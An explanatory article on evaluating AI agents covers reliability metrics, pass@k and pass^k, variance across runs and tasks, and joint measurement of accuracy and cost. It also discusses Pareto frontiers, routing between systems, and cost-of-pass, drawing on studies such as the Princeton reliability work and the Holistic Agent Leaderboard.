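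A test with realistic settings can still be unrealistic in other ways. OpenAI again used difficult prompts, and it turned off its system-level safeguards. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not see a similar increase in unacceptable replies in its online experiments.

### One condition at a time, or several together

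The simplest way to study conditions is to start from a baseline and change one thing at a time. This shows what each change does by itself, but it can miss an *interaction*, where the effect of one condition depends on another. In the first section's example, a system succeeded 45% of the time when a request was hard and the database was slow, and 95% of the time otherwise. A tester who tried hard requests with a fast database, and then easy requests with a slow one, would get 95% both times and conclude that neither problem mattered. The interaction is the effect of a slow database on hard requests minus its effect on easy ones:

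$$(45\%-95\%)-(95\%-95\%)=-50\text{ points}$$

Testing every combination quickly increases the number of runs. Five wordings, three levels of effort, two levels of precision, and a working or faulty database make 60 combinations, compared with 9 when changing one thing at a time. A well-chosen set of 15 can cover every pair of values. The company could also draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in use. This estimates the deployment average without a full grid, but uncommon combinations will rarely appear. I would reserve full grids for conditions with a plausible reason to interact, such as low effort and database errors, since an agent that reasons less may be worse at recovering from an error.

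Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested *conformal prediction* on eight small models at every combination of three precision levels and four temperatures. This method returns a set of possible answers and uses a calibration sample to make the set large enough to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, in this case 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used one of the other 11 combinations, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

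The size of the problem varied greatly between models and datasets, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no consistent ordering of settings from mild to severe, so a tester can't try the two extremes and assume that everything in between is safe. They also conclude that changing either temperature or precision alone can cause the problem. Their experiments support this less well, because they held one setting fixed in deployment but their mismatch averages included calibration runs that differed from deployment in both settings. The results concern how often a set contains the right answer, so they don't show that accuracy would fall in the same way. Changing the temperature doesn't change which single-word answer a model ranks first, so a test of accuracy could miss this failure.

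### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) varied many of these conditions on the same tasks. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an assistant browses the web, reads files and reasons over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used its airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the other 26.

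For each model and benchmark, the team did the following:

- They ran every task five times under the same conditions, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.
- They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of every task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- They injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Timeouts, server errors and rate limits made up three-quarters of the faults.
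- They renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times.
- They asked the agent, after each task, how confident it was that it had succeeded.
- They had a language model check the record of each task for broken rules and judge how serious they were.

From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
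| | Mix of actions | Runs use the same kinds of actions in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when names and formats change |
| | Prompts | Accuracy holds up when the task is reworded |
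| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome is small |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they occur |

Each robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The team kept safety separate because averaging it with the others could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

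### Measuring consistent outcomes

If a task $t$ succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs, the variance of its outcomes is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which is largest at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$. They then average over the $T$ tasks:

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+(2\hat p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

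A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on every task scores 0.36, while one that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1.

With only a few runs, the formula tends to overstate consistency. If an agent's true chance of success is 80% on every task, five runs per task will give an average score of 0.49, because the agent will succeed all five times on some tasks by luck. Multiplying the variance by $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs per task, removes this bias.

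The score also rewards consistent failure. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0. The company should always look at consistency together with accuracy.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily across two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The formula may partly explain this, since a weak model that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. But low scores still mean that many tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others, which is a problem for anyone using the agent.

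Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, which would make separate metrics unnecessary. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. If two agents each fail 10% of the time, the one that always fails on the same identifiable requests is much easier to work around.

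Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording the task affected them more. When the wording changed, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the limited set of actions in τ-bench's airline tasks protected agents from small misreadings, whereas a misreading on GAIA could lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

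The faults were milder than a rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only $0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=2.1\%$ of calls would therefore end in a lasting fault. An agent that made ten calls would have a 19% chance of hitting at least one lasting fault, compared with 89% if every injected fault lasted. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a database that stays down.

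The paraphrases also did not always preserve a task's difficulty. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase of it names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other paraphrases might have made tasks harder by losing information, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to wording alone.

Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost useless for telling successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This matters to the customer-service company, which might want its agent to pass requests to a human when the agent is unsure. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

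The team acknowledges several limitations. Two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and the team ran each with only one scaffold, so other scaffolds could give quite different results. A language model judged safety, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy. Even at zero, small differences in how servers order and round calculations can change the output.

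### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common metrics summarize repeated attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If task $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and attempts are independent, then averaging over $T$ tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^{\,k}$$

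If an agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) is 99.97% and its pass^5 (success on all five) is 32.8%. If an agent always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, both metrics are 80%. One attempt per task would not distinguish the two agents.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in the Claude Code scaffold. The agent solved about 27% of the 107 tasks on an average run. It solved 47 tasks (44%) at least once but only 14 (13%) all three times. If every task had been equally difficult, these figures would have been about 61% and 2%. Of the 34 hardest tasks, the agent solved 11 at least once and one all three times.

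pass@k is useful when somebody can cheaply recognize a success, such as a programmer who runs five versions of some code against a set of tests. A customer usually gets one attempt, so a pass@5 of 99.97% would be little comfort. pass^k is more relevant when the same task recurs or when customers in the same situation should get the same decision.

However, pass^k differs from the probability that $k$ different customers all get good service. If five customers send requests drawn independently from the deployment distribution, the probability that all five requests succeed is the average success rate to the fifth power. This is 32.8% for both of the agents above, even though one has a pass^5 of 80%.

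Estimating these metrics well takes more runs than people might expect. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs of a task, the usual estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the pass@k estimate averages over every possible set of $k$ observed runs, and that its expected value is correct. But a single estimate can be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for which the formula puts pass^8 at 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the correct value is $0.8^8=16.8\%$. The formula would give 20% after nine successes and 100% after ten, and only averages out to 16.8% over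 many tasks or many repetitions of the test.

When a task gives partial credit, the tester must also decide what counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Model rankings by pass^3 were similar for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.80 but changed more at 0.90. A company should choose the threshold before seeing the scores, based on what customers would accept.

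### More tasks or more repeats

A single run can be badly misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run success rates in that study varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points could easily be luck. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same study calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36.

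Those repeats make the score on the same 500 tasks more precise. They don't help nearly as much with performance on new tasks. For $T$ tasks drawn at random, each with $K$ independent runs, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{TK}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variance of success probabilities between tasks, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

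Suppose the average success rate is 80%, with $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2=0.09$ and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2=0.07$. If the company can do 1,000 runs, using 1,000 different requests gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while running 200 requests five times each gives 2.3 points. With only 26 tasks, as on the corrected τ-bench, a 95% interval would extend about 15 points either way with one run per task and 12 points with five. Even unlimited repeats would only narrow it to about 11.5 points either way.

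To estimate average performance in deployment, the company should generally use a new request for every run. Repeating requests is worthwhile when it has few suitable ones, when new ones are expensive to prepare, or when it wants to measure how consistently the system handles the same request.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how to split a budget when the goal is a precise score on a fixed set of tasks. Its main test used recorded LiveCodeBench results for 16 model configurations, each run five times on 880 coding tasks. The aim was to estimate each configuration's average over all 4,400 results from only 1,100 of them. If all five runs of each task agree, one run per task gives exactly that average. But the tester can't know whether the runs agree without repeating some tasks, so the confidence interval has to stay wide.

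Their design uses 880 results to cover every task once and the other 220 to repeat randomly chosen tasks. The tester counts how many of the 220 pairs disagree. If a task succeeds with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance between runs. Few disagreements therefore justify a narrow interval. The simpler of their two main methods gives a margin of about 1.0 point either way if no pairs disagree and 3.6 points if 44 do. Drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 results at random would give a margin of about 2 points for a success rate of 80%.

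The experiment used a more precise method, also based on the number of disagreements. Its intervals were narrower than those from random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The advantage largely disappeared in other settings. With up to two agent attempts per path, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons, and it gave wider intervals when the design skipped some tasks to allow more repeats. Because the target is a fixed set of results, even a very narrow interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how the system would perform on new tasks.

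The customer-service company can still borrow the idea of repeating a random subset, for example by running all 900 test requests once and 225 of them a second time. If 45 of the 225 pairs disagreed, the estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ would be half the 20% disagreement rate, or 0.10. With an overall success rate of 80%, the total variance is 0.16, which leaves about 0.06 for differences between requests. The company could use these figures in the standard-error formula to plan its next test. It should run some of the repeats at different times of day, because runs made minutes apart may share the same server load and database problems.

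## Measuring accuracy and cost on the same runs

Repeated attempts can do more than reveal how consistent an agent is. If a developer has some way to check the agent's work, it can let the agent try again after each failure and so raise its score. Suppose an agent solves a programming task on 60% of attempts, each attempt costs 1 cent, and a set of tests shows whether the code works. If $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt, $c$ is the cost of an attempt, and the agent gets up to $k$ independent attempts but stops at the first success, its success rate is the pass@$k$ from the previous section, $1-(1-p)^k$, and its expected cost is

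$$c\times\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

With up to five attempts, the agent succeeds 99.0% of the time at an average cost of 1.65 cents. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would place this version 39 points above the single-attempt version, although both use the same model. An accuracy ranking can therefore partly reflect how much was spent on each agent's runs.

*Joint measurement* means recording several metrics on the same runs, which preserves the relation between them as well as their averages. If accuracy and cost came from different runs, the developer could report the 99.0% accuracy from five attempts next to the 1 cent cost of one attempt, though neither version achieves both. Separate averages also don't show which tasks produced which costs. For system A in the customer-service example, disputed requests make up 5% of the traffic but 26% of the cost, and A fails on most of them.

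### Simple retries against complex agents

Much of the case for measuring agents this way comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, which a journal published in 2025. They studied HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which several elaborate agents had claimed top accuracy. They retested three of these agents. LDB debugs code that fails, LATS explores alternative ways of writing it, and Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before it tries again. All three check their code against example tests that come with each problem. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler strategies that use the same tests:

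- *Retry* calls the model up to five times at a temperature of zero, stopping when the code passes.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature to 0.5, so that the attempts differ more.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

Each agent ran five times. The best complex agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version of LDB and cost less than half as much.

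None of the three agents' papers reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that compared a new agent with these simple strategies on HumanEval. Researchers had therefore credited planning and reflection with gains that extra attempts alone might have produced. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques may still help with harder programming tasks.

Retrying works especially well on HumanEval because the tests reveal most failures. A customer-service agent has no such tests, and it can't try several refunds and then choose the correct one. Still, when a new agent makes many more model calls than the old one, a company should suspect that the extra calls explain any improvement. It can check by giving the old agent the same budget.

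### Drawing a Pareto frontier

A system is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other tested system is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Evaluators can find the frontier for accuracy and cost by sorting the systems from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that is more accurate than all the cheaper ones.

For example, *The Open Agent Leaderboard* compares complete agents on six benchmarks. The first four columns show its published top five. The last column shows what a company could get for the same money by dividing tasks at random between the first- and fourth-ranked agents.

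| Agent | Model | Success | Cost per task | Random mix at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | \$8.54 | 73% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | \$8.03 | 72.3% |
| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | \$4.39 | 67.2% |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | \$0.66 | 62% |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | \$3.78 | 66.4% |

Among these five, only the last is off the frontier, because the same agent with Gemini has the same rounded success rate at about a sixth of the cost. Random mixing removes two more. If a company sends a share $q$ of its tasks to system 1 and the rest to system 2, its averages are

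$$\text{cost}=q\,c_1+(1-q)\,c_2,\qquad \text{success}=q\,s_1+(1-q)\,s_2$$

As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace a straight line between the two systems, and the company can reach any point on it by choosing $q$. Sending 47% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and 53% to the Gemini agent costs \$4.39 per task, the same as Smolagents, and succeeds slightly more often. A mix that costs the same as Claude Code also beats it by about five points.

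The systems that remain are corners of the *convex hull*, the outline a string would make if stretched around all the points on the graph. Kapoor and colleagues draw their frontiers this way, which is why a single call to GPT-4 is not on their HumanEval frontier. The hull can leave out many frontier points. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), a study of how to assign models to the steps of a workflow, found that only 6 of the 15 frontier points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, were on the hull. Dropping the other nine lost little, because the six covered almost exactly the same area as all fifteen.

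On a plot of accuracy against cost, the line between two systems is also a useful baseline for more complicated ways of combining them. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares teams of two different models with a weighted average of what each model achieves when it fills both roles. It warns that gains of two or three points over this baseline could be noise.

Random mixing has drawbacks that a graph of averages doesn't show. The company has to maintain two systems, and two customers with the same complaint may get different treatment by chance.

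### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), extended joint measurement to nine models and nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Earlier comparisons were patchy. On only two of these benchmarks had anyone tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold. The HAL team made 21,730 runs at a total cost of about \$40,000, and its software logged the tokens and cost of every model call. (A *token* is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token.)

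Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a very cheap model, was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, while GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini were each on it in four.

HAL's frontiers start at zero accuracy and zero cost, because a company can always choose not to use an agent. This makes it harder for a cheap model to reach the frontier, since it has to do at least as well as using a better model on some tasks and no agent on the rest. But a customer-service company without an agent still has to pay someone to answer customers, so its cost isn't zero.

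Online Mind2Web tests how well agents use websites. Claude Sonnet 4 cost \$1,577 to run on it in a scaffold called Browser-Use, while GPT-5 cost \$171 in one called SeeAct. The GPT-5 agent was also slightly more accurate, scoring 42.3% to the Claude agent's 40.0%, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website. The agents differed in both model and scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the ninefold difference in cost.

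The team also compared lower and higher reasoning effort for the same model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort lowered accuracy or left it unchanged, which suggests that these models gained no consistent benefit from more reasoning. The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so larger budgets might have helped more.

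Choosing a scaffold involved more of a trade-off. A general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than a specialized one in 20 of 24 comparisons. But the specialized scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which involves fixing real software bugs.

These results support any particular ranking less well than they support the general claim that price is a poor guide to accuracy. Most of HAL's benchmarks are small, and a later analysis, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026), could not rule out chance for 27 of 35 accuracy gains along the frontiers of seven benchmarks.

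### Newer leaderboards

The newest of HAL's nine models came out in August 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. The website added some later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but Princeton University has paused these updates to work on measuring reliability. The website's current tables still contain large differences in cost between agents with the same score. Two agents share the top score of 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but one cost \$111.11 and the other \$1.74. On the airline customer-service tasks, two agents tie for first at 56.0%, but one cost \$42.11 and the other \$11.36.

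The best evidence for current models comes from games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports ratings for 39 models across ten games in Game Arena, and each model's cost per turn, adjusted for differences between games.

| Model | Rating | Cost per turn | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 27.7¢ | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 7.2¢ | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 13.2¢ | No |
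| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 14.2¢ | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 2.4¢ | Yes |

GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much per turn as Gemini 4 Argon and had a lower rating. Argon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is within the margin of error, but Argon cost about half as much. The most expensive of the eleven highest-rated models, Gemini 4 Carbon, was also the best, unlike in most of HAL's benchmarks. More expensive models therefore do sometimes perform better, but a company has to measure whether they do on its own tasks, because skill at games is weak evidence of skill at handling refunds.

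A frontier narrows the choice of models but doesn't determine which one to use. In May 2026, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions and found three on the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost \$20.68 for the whole test, while GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, scored 0.325 and cost \$3.73. Claude cost 5.5 times as much for a score 14.5% higher, but the \$17 difference is trivial next to the cost of a wrong treatment.

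### What to count as cost

The company should include everything it pays to handle a request, whether or not the agent succeeds:

- all model calls, including failed calls, retries and calls to any smaller models that classify or check requests;
- fees for tools and hosting;
- the time of people who check or correct the agent's work;
- one-time costs, such as developing prompts, spread over the expected number of requests.

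Failed runs deserve particular attention because they often cost more than successful ones. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* reports that they cost 20% to 54% more. If 80% of runs succeed at \$1.00 each and the rest fail at \$1.50 each, the average run costs \$1.10, so a company that looked only at successful runs would budget too little.

Human checking can cost as much as the model. If a person checks one in ten of A's replies at \$1 per check, this adds an average of \$0.10 per request, nearly doubling A's average cost of \$0.115.

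One-time costs matter less as use grows. In an experiment with HotpotQA, Kapoor and colleagues spent money up front to find prompts that were shorter than the standard ones but about as accurate. The shorter prompts reduced the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. The customer-service company handles that many requests in about an hour.

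Response time is better reported as a separate metric, in seconds, because converting it to dollars requires a judgment about what a customer's time is worth. The tester should also measure it under normal load. Because the HAL team ran many agents at once, it warns that its timings may include delays that real use would not have, such as those from rate limits on model calls. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, recommend keeping risk separate too, since deleting the wrong data takes few tokens but can do great harm.

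Even the model bill is easy to get wrong. An agent sends its whole history back to the model with each new call, and developers charge less for text that they have *cached*, or stored, from an earlier call. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the cost as

$$C=(I-R-W)\,p_I+R\,p_R+W\,p_W+O\,p_O$$

Here $I$ is the total number of input tokens, $R$ the number read from the cache, $W$ the number written to it, and $O$ the number of output tokens. Each $p$ is the price of the corresponding kind of token. Suppose a run uses 200,000 input tokens, with 170,000 read from the cache and 20,000 written to it, and produces 4,000 output tokens. At invented prices per million tokens of \$3 for new input, \$0.30 for cache reads, \$3.75 for cache writes and \$15 for output, the run costs about \$0.22. Charging all input at the new-input price would give \$0.66.

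Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 HAL runs with this formula. The median published cost was correct, but at least one in twenty published costs was at least five times the recalculated cost. In the worst case, HAL's records apparently included cached tokens twice and listed \$489.29 for a run that should have cost \$41.76. That error is larger than the ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web, so it makes sense to check the token counts before acting on a surprising cost difference.

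Costs also depend on the test sample. The 20 hardest of the 48 SWE-bench tasks in their analysis cost \$4.38 per attempt, compared with \$2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. Testing only medium tasks, which are the most useful for telling agents apart, would underestimate the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

The customer-service test has the opposite problem, because it contains too many disputed requests. The unweighted average cost over its 900 requests is \$0.283 for A and \$0.273 for B, so B looks cheaper. With the real mix of requests, A costs \$0.115 and B costs \$0.141. The company has to reweight costs the same way it reweights success rates.

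The way people use a system can change its cost even if the questions stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark in which a model receives a novel and all the questions about it at once. Real users would tend to ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again for each. They compared giving the model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages, and the two methods were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much when the questions came together, but less than a twentieth as much when they came separately.

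### Sending each request to the better system

With the real mix of requests, A succeeds more often than B (89.2% against 88.5%) and costs less. A company that saw only these averages would reject B. Random mixing wouldn't help either, since every mix is worse than A alone. But the results by type show that B is better at complex and disputed requests. If the company sends simple requests to A and the rest to B, it gets

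$$0.70\times96\%+0.25\times88\%+0.05\times70\%=92.7\%$$

$$0.70\times\$0.05+0.25\times\$0.24+0.05\times\$0.50=\$0.120$$

| Policy | Success | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| A for everything | 89.2% | \$0.115 |
| B for everything | 88.5% | \$0.141 |
| A or B by coin toss | 88.9% | \$0.128 |
| B for disputed requests, A for the rest | 90.7% | \$0.110 |
| A for simple requests, B for the rest | 92.7% | \$0.120 |

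The last policy resolves 35,000 more requests a month than using A for everything and costs \$5,000 more, or about 14 cents for each additional request resolved. Of the eight ways to assign the three request types to the two systems, only the last two policies in the table are on the frontier, so neither using A for everything nor using B for everything is on it.

The company could not have learned this from the two pairs of averages, which would have been the same if B had been 0.7 points less successful and 2.6 cents more expensive than A on every type of request. In that case, B would have been useless. The company can tell the two cases apart because it recorded the type, outcome and cost of each run. It can also use these records to look for other ways to divide requests, such as by language or length, though it should confirm any promising division on new requests.

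This calculation assumes that the company knows the type of each request before choosing a system. In practice, a customer might open with a question about a delivery date and start disputing a charge three messages later. The company would need a classifier that works from the first message, and the classifier would make mistakes. If it sends a share $e$ of each type to the wrong system, and these requests are no harder or easier than the others, the success rate is

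$$92.7\%-e\times(0.70\times6+0.25\times8+0.05\times30)\text{ points}=92.7\%-7.7e\text{ points}$$

If 10% of requests go to the wrong system, success falls to 91.9% and the cost rises to about \$0.122, plus the cost of the classifier. Routing would still resolve more requests than A alone as long as the classifier was wrong less than 45% of the time. The advantage is therefore quite robust to classification errors, unless most of them fall on the requests where the choice of system matters most.

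The company could also send every request to A first and pass the failures to B, like the escalation strategy on HumanEval, so that it wouldn't have to classify requests. It would then need a way to detect A's failures and undo any changes A had made to the customer's account.

### Cost-of-pass

Some evaluators prefer to combine accuracy and cost into one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

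$$\text{cost-of-pass}=\frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. An agent that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time therefore has a cost-of-pass of 1.67 cents. The version with up to five attempts has the same cost-of-pass, since its cost and success rate rise by the same factor. Because retrying alone can't improve the metric, it is a good way to avoid ranking agents higher just for spending more.

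Erol and colleagues calculate the ratio for each problem and then average the results, which can give a very different figure from dividing the overall averages. For system A, dividing the averages gives $0.115/0.892$, or about \$0.129, which is what the company spends per resolved request if each customer gets one attempt. Averaging the ratios for each request type gives \$0.174, the expected cost per request of retrying until every request succeeds. The second figure is higher mainly because disputed requests cost \$1.50 per success with A. Interpreting it as the cost of retrying assumes that all requests of one type are equally difficult and that the company can recognize a success.

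If a system never solves some problem, its cost-of-pass there is infinite. A short test can produce this result by chance, since a system that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Erol and colleagues keep the average finite by including a human expert as a fallback, which caps the cost of each problem at the expert's fee. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the average cost per problem with this fallback was \$2.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini and \$15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama is much cheaper per token. On simple arithmetic word problems, the averages were closer, at \$0.11 for o3-mini and \$0.19 for Llama.

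Cost-of-pass leaves out how much a success is worth. It is \$0.1289 for A alone and \$0.1294 for routing simple requests to A and the rest to B. A company that minimized it would therefore use A alone, giving up 35,000 additional resolved requests a month to save \$5,000. It would also choose A for complex requests, because A costs \$0.25 per success and B costs \$0.27. But each additional success from using B on complex requests costs only \$0.50, probably less than handing a failed request to a human agent.

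For the same reason, cost-of-pass penalizes methods that improve accuracy by doing more work on each problem. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, rarely justified its cost. This is largely because five votes cost five times as much, so they lower cost-of-pass only if they make success more than five times as likely, which is impossible for a problem the model already solves more than 20% of the time. Voting could still be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive.

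The ratio also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A refusal and a refund to the wrong card each count as one failed attempt, but the mistaken refund is much harder to fix by trying again.

### Prices that change

Dollar costs go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, and some HAL records used the old price. Counting tokens instead of dollars can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but in only one when they used dollars.

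This is a reason to keep better records, and it doesn't weaken the case for measuring cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know which ideas improve models and may prefer a measure that stays fixed, from companies choosing a product, for whom falling prices matter. They recommend publishing token counts with the dollar cost so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. Given the errors in HAL's records, the company should also count cached tokens separately and record the exact model version and the date of the prices.

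If prices change, the company can recalculate costs from these records without new runs. If B's costs fell by half, B alone would cost \$0.071 per request and would join the frontier, while sending A the simple requests and B the rest would cost \$0.078. The company would need a new test only if it used the savings to change the system, for example by giving B more attempts.

### Tests of maximum capability

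A developer may want to know the most that a model can do, especially when the capability is dangerous. The tester should then set the cost limit by what a determined user could afford, which may be far above an ordinary company's budget. If a criminal group could spend \$10,000, a test that stopped at \$10 would be misleading.

But the tester should still measure cost, because a model's maximum performance often has no clear meaning without a budget. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from close to zero with a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. None of these figures is AlphaCode's maximum, and a graph of success against spending is more informative than any one of them because it shows how much an attacker would have to pay and whether success is still rising where the test stops.

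A tester can't find the maximum accuracy just by choosing the most expensive settings, because higher reasoning effort didn't improve accuracy in most of HAL's comparisons. The tester has to try several settings and scaffolds and report the best result along with the total spent on the search. Kapoor and colleagues argue that even researchers who care only about finding better designs need cost data, because otherwise they can't tell whether a gain came from a new idea or from more attempts.

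## Measuring safety and usefulness together

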